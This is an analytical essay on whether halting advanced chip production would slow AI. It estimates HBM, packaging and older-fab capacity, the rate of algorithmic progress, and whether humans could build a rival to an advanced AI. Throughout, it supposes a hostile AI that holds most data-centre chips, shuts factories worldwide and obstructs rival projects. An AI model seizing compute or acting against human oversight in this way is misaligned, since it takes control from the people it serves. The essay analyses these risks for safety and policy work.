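HBM looks like the biggest obstacle to making new accelerators, because only three companies produce nearly all of it and the newest kind is made in very advanced factories. Samsung has begun making the bottom layer of its latest stacks on a 4-nanometre process, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC. A halt would stop production of that layer. But the HBM2 in the V100 used older processes throughout, so memory companies could return to a simpler design if their factories survived.

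In that case, HBM would probably be plentiful. A Blackwell chip has eight stacks and provides about 2.5 H100e, so the accelerators projected for the last quarter of 2026 would need roughly 30 million stacks. One stack of the newest generation moves data faster than all four stacks on a V100, so that quarter's supply could equip about 30 million V100-class chips with one stack each, if designers adapted the chips to the newer memory.

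A hostile AI or a treaty might shut the HBM factories as well. Chipmakers could then use the ordinary graphics memory used in gaming cards. Nvidia's Titan RTX, released in 2018, had this memory, with slightly more arithmetic speed than the V100 and three quarters of its memory bandwidth. HBM is less essential to slower chips than to faster ones, because a chip as fast as an H100 would often sit idle with memory that slow.

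Making graphics memory still requires an operating memory factory. Groq avoided separate memory by keeping the model's weights on the processor, in a type of memory called SRAM. SRAM is extremely fast, and each chip can read 80 terabytes a second from it, but it takes up so much silicon that a chip holds only 230 megabytes.

A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter takes up 70 gigabytes, so it needs at least 304 of these chips, while a single H100 can barely hold it. The 304 chips would draw about 84 kilowatts and take more than six wafers to make. A trillion-parameter model like Kimi K2.6 would need around 4,300 chips and 1.2 megawatts, not counting memory for users' conversations.

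Such a system can still be economical when it is busy, because its 304 chips together match the arithmetic speed of 58 H100s and can serve many people quickly. It is a poor choice for a small owner or for training, which needs much more memory per parameter. Tesla had a related problem with Dojo, a 7-nanometre system that put 25 chips in one wafer-sized package without HBM. Patel considers Dojo excellent for older image-recognition models but badly suited to language models.

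Packaging would also limit how many chips could be made. Companies connect a processor to HBM by mounting both on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring. DRAMeXchange reports that factories make interposers on 65- and 55-nanometre processes, so these factories would keep running if advanced chip production stopped. Zeng puts TSMC's target for this kind of packaging at 125,000 wafers a month. With about 30 V100-size packages on each wafer, that would be enough for 45 million chips a year.

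However, TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan. A war there could leave factories elsewhere able to make processors but unable to connect them to HBM. In that case, graphics memory would again be the easier choice.

### How many factories, and where

Industry groups define their capacity categories differently, so the number of wafers from 12- to 28-nanometre lines has to be estimated. SEMI (2025), a trade association for chip manufacturing, forecast that total capacity at factories using 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size, would reach 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028. At its projected growth of 7% a year, capacity would be about 9.7 million at the end of 2026. Roughly 1 million of those are at 7 nanometres and finer, according to SemiMedia's *Global 300mm fab capacity to hit record by 2028* (2025).

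Most of the other 8.7 million can't make good AI processors. Memory factories account for a large part, and many of the rest use processes far coarser than 28 nanometres.

TSMC's revenue gives a better starting point. The company earned roughly $6 billion from its 16- and 20-nanometre class in 2024. At CSET's price of about $4,000 a wafer, that is about 130,000 wafers a month. Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and SMIC also have 12- to 16-nanometre-class lines. If their combined capacity is slightly larger than TSMC's, the world total is around 300,000 wafers a month. The true figure could easily be half or twice that.

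SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) covers more than 1,600 chip factories of every kind, including some not yet built. Making 300,000 wafers a month would take only about ten large factories, at 30,000 each. Factories of this type are spread over several countries. GlobalFoundries has a 12- and 14-nanometre factory in New York State, Samsung has 14-nanometre lines in Texas and South Korea, and SMIC has one in Shanghai. TSMC uses similar processes in Taiwan and Nanjing, and has built a factory for them in Japan.

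Taiwan had 68% of contract manufacturing capacity at 16/14 nanometres and finer in 2023, and TrendForce expected that share to fall to 60% by 2027, according to Voronoi. Both figures include the most advanced processes, where Taiwan is strongest, so its share of 12- to 16-nanometre capacity alone is probably smaller.

China is the fastest-growing producer of chips at 28 nanometres and coarser. I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* gives a forecast that China would have 39% of this capacity by 2027. Taiwan, Singapore and Germany also have 28-nanometre factories. Stopping all AI chip production would therefore involve far more sites and governments than stopping only leading-edge production.

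AI chips made on 28-nanometre lines would use a huge amount of power. By CSET's figures, a 28-nanometre wafer holds about half as many transistors as a 16/12-nanometre one, and those transistors use almost four times as much electricity. If factories devoted 100,000 28-nanometre wafers a month to training chips, they might add 3 million H100e a year, but those chips would draw about 27 gigawatts, as much as all the accelerators sold by the end of 2026.

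### What else needs those factories

The older lines already have customers, so each wafer used for AI chips is one fewer for other products. The 12- to 16-nanometre lines make processors for cars, televisions and network equipment, while those above 16 nanometres make chips for medical devices and power systems.

Chip factories had little spare capacity in 2026. SemiMedia reports an IDC forecast that Chinese contract factories would run at more than 90% of capacity. Even the oldest lines, which use 200-millimetre wafers and can't make AI processors, were nearly 90% full according to TrendForce (2026). AI was one reason these lines were busy, because every server needs chips that control its power supply. A government that shut them to free up engineers or materials could end up unable to build servers.

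In 2021, carmakers couldn't get enough cheap chips. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage reduced their production by 7.7 million vehicles and their revenue by $210 billion.

A production halt would make competition for the 12- to 16-nanometre lines much worse. Customers for about a million leading-edge wafers a month would need another supplier, and many would turn to those lines. Makers of phones, laptops and ordinary server processors would be bidding against AI companies for 300,000 wafers. If the leading-edge factories were intact, their owners might convert some of them to older processes, but inspectors would then have to check that those factories hadn't resumed making advanced chips.

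Moving a design to another factory also takes time. Each manufacturer has its own rules for the size and spacing of circuits, so Nvidia couldn't send its V100 plans to Samsung or SMIC and expect working chips. *Defying Moore* estimates that a typical design project takes about 18 months. Reordering the V100 from TSMC would be quicker, since the design already works there, though wafers would still spend about three months in the factory. Buyers would also have to keep old software running, because Nvidia dropped support for the V100 from its main programming tools in 2025.

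Patel says that all of China's 7- and 14-nanometre capacity depends on lithography machines from ASML. These machines need spare parts and specialist engineers, so if the cause of the halt also cut off ASML's parts and service, output would fall as machines broke down. Patel expects China to have a fully domestic supply of deep ultraviolet machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, compared with the hundreds that ASML makes.

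### How much computing power they could add each year

Yearly output depends on how many wafers go to AI and how much computing power each provides:

H100e a year = wafers a month × 12 × share used for AI × good chips per wafer × speed of each chip relative to an H100

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 62 chips the size of a V100 or H100, but defects ruin some of them. Live in the Future estimates that more than 90% of small 14-nanometre chips work, which would imply that fewer than half of chips eight times as large do. However, designers include spare units so that a chip with a few defects can still be sold. If 40 chips per wafer are usable and each is an eighth as fast as an H100, one wafer provides 5 H100e.

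The high case below assumes a new design with 0.3 times the H100's speed, or 12 H100e per wafer. This design would be faster than Groq's chip but only half as fast as the Galileo simulation. All three cases use 300,000 wafers a month.

| Case | Share of wafers used for AI | H100e per wafer | H100e a year (millions) | Power added each year (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
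| Middle | 10% | 5 | 1.8 | 4 |
| High | 25% | 12 | 11 | 15 |

The power column includes only the chips' consumption, calculated from the V100's efficiency in the first two cases and the Groq chip's in the third. Servers and cooling would roughly double these figures.

The result depends most on the share of wafers used for AI chips, which varies more than twelvefold between the low and high cases, while computing power per wafer varies by a factor of 2.4. Total capacity is uncertain by perhaps a factor of two in either direction. The middle case needs about as many wafers as the production lines might have spare in a normal year, and a government that treated AI as a wartime priority could take far more. Unless chip designers avoided HBM, the high case would also need about 36 million packages a year, most of what TSMC's advanced packaging lines could supply.

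If the 49 million H100e projected for the end of 2026 failed at 3% a year, 1.5 million would be lost annually. Measured only by computing power, the middle case would replace slightly more than that, but it would fall well short at a 9% failure rate. The new chips would also be much worse than the lost ones at running large models, and designs better than the V100 would take at least a year and a half to arrive.

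## Would the remaining capacity be enough to build a rival to an advanced AI?

People could almost certainly rebuild today's AI with the remaining chips, and could probably keep improving on it for years. Matching an advanced AI would be harder, because that AI might control most of the chips. If it held the hyperscalers' data centres, it would have about 35 million of the 49 million H100 equivalents (H100e) projected for the end of 2026, leaving 14 million for everyone else.

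### Would stopping the factories only delay AI?

In an online discussion in November 2021, one participant suggested that destroying every chip factory on Earth would be a decisive step against dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, disagreed. He argued that people would rebuild the factories within a generation, or that algorithms would improve until the old GPU farms (data centres full of graphics chips) could run artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do intellectual work as well as people. He thought the world would have changed by then but would not obviously be safer.

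Another participant replied that a ten-year delay could be decisive on its own. For someone who expects AI to kill everyone in six months to two years, it would give people 5 to 20 times as long to work out how to make AI safe. The two positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky was asking whether the danger would return, and the reply was about what people could do in the meantime.

A third view was that the effect depends on how many computers are lost. Losing more of them slows AI further but also does more damage to the economy, and ordinary processors could do much of the work of GPUs. In a later discussion, a sceptic put the GPU's advantage at about 20-fold. If the computing needed to train a model to a given standard halves every 16 months, that progress would take nearly six years to make up the difference. It would probably take longer, because researchers learn by training models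 and could train far fewer on slow chips.

Yudkowsky did describe a measure that would suspend AGI development indefinitely, but it would also have to remove existing GPU farms and prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. He considered this unrealistic and used it only as an illustration. Existing chips are a much bigger obstacle to such a suspension now than in 2021. The pre-2024 accelerators in Epoch AI's data add up to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, about 3% of the total projected for the end of 2026.

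David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, proposed in April 2026 that governments get rid of both the factories and the chips. The United States and China would agree to shut down the supply chain for advanced chips and check each other's compliance. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps at well above the market price.

Krueger thinks governments could find most of the existing AI chips because data centres need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide. The evidence only partly supports this. Five companies own most of the chips, but Epoch AI's survey of data centres covers only about 46% of working capacity, and gaming cards are spread across many millions of homes.

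Krueger is less confident about older technology. To be reliable, a ban might have to cover older chips too, and the older the chips it covers, the harder it is to enforce. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI itself if a decade of progress in AI hardware were undone. But a ban that went back only a decade, to 2016, would leave factories able to make AI chips, since Nvidia released the 16-nanometre P100 that year. Krueger also expects the plan to become less effective over time, as chips spread and open-weight models improve. Governments would then find it harder to rule out that someone was building a dangerous system on leftover hardware.

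### Could an advanced AI run on a few chips?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090, the best gaming card at the time, could run an AI as good at science as John von Neumann, and at human speed. He assumes that researchers have had about three years to make the algorithm more efficient.

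Byrnes uses the brain as an upper limit. It has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on at most about one signal a second. If one signal is worth one arithmetic operation, the brain's speed is at most:

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 signal a second × 1 FLOP = 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

An RTX 4090 can do nearly the same, about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes also estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of learned information, which the card could read 100 times a second. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader pointed out that some people have memorised thousands of books, but kept his 75% estimate. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so an AI at the new limit would need at least five cards.

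Training might also take little computing power. A brain running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 20 years performs about 6 × 10²² operations, as many as Prime Intellect used to train INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024. If Byrnes is right, small groups already have enough computing power to train a human-level AI and lack only the method.

Several people have argued that Byrnes underestimates the hardware needed. A commenter on his essay objected that a gaming card reaches its rated speed only when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, whereas few of the brain's connections are active at any moment. Jacob Cannell, who also writes on brains and AI, estimated that training would take around 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to run a human-level AI, 3,000 times Byrnes's figure. Byrnes thinks that if he is badly wrong, it will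 most likely be because researchers miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with much more hardware.

A rival would still be possible after a halt, even if each AI needed the forecasters' figure of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 49 million H100e could run about 65,000 such AIs, or about 190 million at Byrnes's figure. A million gaming cards gathered in data centres could run 40 at the forecasters' figure or 120,000 at Byrnes's. These estimates are based only on arithmetic speed. Memory and the links between chips often limit today's large models, so the real numbers could be far lower.

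The main weakness of the argument that a few chips would be enough is that it relies on an algorithm nobody has. Byrnes doesn't expect today's language models to become AGI, and thinks AGI will require a different kind of AI that researchers haven't discovered yet. His critics reply that the first version of a new method is usually inefficient. They expect someone with a large cluster to build a very capable AI more than a year before anyone could train one on a gaming card. A group with little hardware would then be trying to catch up with an AI that already existed.

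### How fast the necessary computing power falls

Current methods also need less computing power each year to produce an equally good model. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the training computation for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. After *t* years, a training run would need:

FLOP needed = FLOP needed today ÷ (yearly fall)^*t*

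The largest training runs of late 2026 probably take around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A million average gaming cards in data centres, running at 25% utilisation, would need nearly 13 years to complete one. The table shows how long their owner would have to wait for better methods before the cards could train an equally good model in one year.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.7 years |
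| 10-fold | 1.1 years |
| 50-fold | 8 months |

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The range is wide because leading developers rarely disclose how much computation they use and models soon reach the top score on any one test. None of the estimates fully covers reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that come to between 3-fold and 4-fold.

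At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the computation needed to match an existing model falls 60-fold each year. MIRI is a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. The median in the same data is 16-fold, and the author expects about 20-fold over the next year. A commenter objected that the 60-fold figure depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match those two models with less.

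It is also doubtful whether the fall would continue at the same speed after a halt. Earlier research estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations of that period on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that untested innovations added less than another tenfold.

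Most of the remaining gain seems to come from a few changes that help large models more than small ones. The main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In one comparison, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, concludes that much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from larger training runs. Epoch AI finds this plausible but warns that the conclusions are extrapolated from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger.

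Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found a similar pattern. Three improvements that work at any size made a small model 3.5 times as efficient. The transformer has a 10- to 50-fold advantage, but only in large training runs. Josephson expects hardware limits to slow progress without stopping it, since researchers would still find improvements that work at any size.

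Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that restricting research on algorithms would probably achieve little if computing power kept growing, because existing algorithms would become more efficient as training runs grew. If chip production stopped instead, these gains would end once developers were using all the chips they could get. People with only gaming cards could not do training runs large enough for some improvements to work. For them, it is safer to assume that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability would fall 2- or 3-fold a year, rather than tenfold.

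Better training data would improve models even with a fixed number of chips. Some recent progress comes from training small models on the outputs of stronger ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training computation. After a halt, people could keep doing this as long as they had access to a stronger model.

### Repeating today's AI, improving on it or matching an opponent

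Reproducing today's AI is the easiest goal and may not require any training. Open-weight models are already within several months of the best closed ones, so anyone with a copy and a suitable server would have most of today's abilities on the first day of a halt. To match the best closed models, people could take advantage of the falling computation needs described above, because they would be aiming for abilities already shown to be possible.

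AI would improve more slowly than it does now. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also improve tenfold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to 50 times more computing power each year. A halt in advanced chip production would eventually end the growth in computing power, leaving only the improvement in methods, which would probably slow down too.

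How long a developer would take to match an opponent with more chips depends on the ratio between their stocks. An opponent with 35 million H100 equivalents (H100e) has 2.5 times as much as the 14 million left to everyone else. If the computing needed to train a given model falls tenfold a year, everyone else combined could train it about five months after the opponent could. If it falls only twofold a year, the delay is 16 months. Against an opponent with all 49 million H100e, the owner of a million gaming cards would be three years behind at the tenfold rate and ten years behind at the twofold rate.

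Better methods would not close these gaps, because the opponent would be improving its methods too. The gaps might even widen if AI did most of the research, since an opponent with more chips could run more AI researchers and more experiments. Epoch AI describes a debate about whether AI research by AIs would speed up without new hardware. The answer depends on how much faster methods improve when research effort increases, which researchers call the returns to software research. Progress slows if the returns are below 1, but if they are above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and an early lead could grow very quickly. Current estimates fall on both sides of 1.

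### Three stocks of chips

The table compares what people could do with different sets of chips. The third column assumes that final training runs get a tenth of the capacity. The last column uses yearly losses of 9% and 3%. The first two rows leave out new chips from older factories.

| Chips available | H100e at the start (millions) | Runs of Grok 4's size per year | H100e after ten years (millions) |
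|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators | 49 | 120 | 19–36 |
| All except the hyperscalers' | 14 | 35 | 5–10 |
| One million gaming cards | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02–0.04 |
| New chips from older factories (middle estimate) | 1.8 after one year | 3 | 12–16 |

**All accelerators.** If the owners linked enough data centres, developers could use a tenth of the stock to train a model with 6 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, 12 times the largest training runs of late 2026. Training runs that kept growing fivefold a year would reach that size in about a year and a half. After that, progress would depend on better methods or on taking chips from other uses. The chips would last for a decade or more, so a halt of this kind would not prevent anyone with access to them from building a more advanced AI.

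Without the hyperscalers' chips, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose most of their computing power, because they rent it mainly from those companies. But 1% of the remaining 14 million H100 equivalents could repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in three and a half months. At the end of 2025, xAI had enough chips to do it in 24 days if it used them for nothing else.

Going much further would probably require several owners to combine their data centres, perhaps in both the United States and China. A tenth of the 14 million H100e could do 3.5 times as much computation in a year as the largest runs of late 2026, but no single site today has that much capacity (1.4 million H100e). The owners would have the most powerful AI in the world if the hyperscalers' chips were switched off, but they would be months or more behind an opponent who was using those chips.

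If only consumer hardware and older-node chips remained, a million gaming cards in data centres would take about 15 months to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's, and they would run the resulting model poorly. A trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2.6 would need at least 42 of the common 12-gigabyte cards just to hold its weights, and the cards would exchange data slowly. Most people would use much smaller models, which they could improve by fine-tuning.

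New chips from older factories would matter more every year. In the middle estimate, a tenth of the first year's output could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in a little over four months. After ten years, the surviving chips would amount to 12 to 16 million H100e, about as much as everyone except the hyperscalers is likely to have at the end of 2026. They would draw around 30 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the problem would return, and probably in less than a generation. The problem would take much longer to return if the factories made only 0.4 million H100e a year, the low estimate, or if whoever stopped the advanced factories also stopped the older ones.

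### Power, networks, staff and freedom to organise

These estimates all assume that people could use the chips they had. The full stock at the end of 2026 would need 50 to 60 gigawatts of power, including servers and cooling, and the 14 million H100e outside the hyperscalers would need about 16 gigawatts. A million gaming computers would need only about 0.3 gigawatts, and their owners could run them in many places.

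Large training runs would stop in a long blackout even if every chip survived, because 10,000 H100s with their servers and cooling need about 14 megawatts. Smaller systems could keep running, since solar panels on a few houses could support several gaming computers. One of Byrnes's critics expected an unmaintained power grid to fail within days and the chips to be useless within two weeks. Byrnes answered that solar panels last for 30 years and could power chips directly, and the critic accepted this for systems that don't depend on the grid.

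Losing the internet would end training on scattered chips and cut off people who rent computing power from a distant data centre. Anyone who had already downloaded a model could still run it, and a project inside one building could continue if it had its training data on site.

A rival project would need experienced people as well as chips. Many people who have trained very large models work for the companies that own or rent the most hardware, so a group that lost access to those companies' chips might also lose access to their staff. DeepSeek and others have published detailed descriptions of their methods, which helps. Krueger's plan would make recruiting harder for anyone trying to restart chip production, because governments might monitor people who had worked in the industry. He thinks this would not require anything close to mass surveillance.

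How freely people could organise a rival project would depend on what had stopped chip production. Governments that ended it by treaty would probably restrict large training runs too. A hostile AI that could stop production worldwide might also be able to find and obstruct a project that needed thousands of chips and hundreds of people. Small groups fine-tuning open-weight models would be harder to notice but also the furthest behind. A war over Taiwan might have the opposite effect, because governments on both sides would have strong reasons to keep training AI and could take chips from other users for it.
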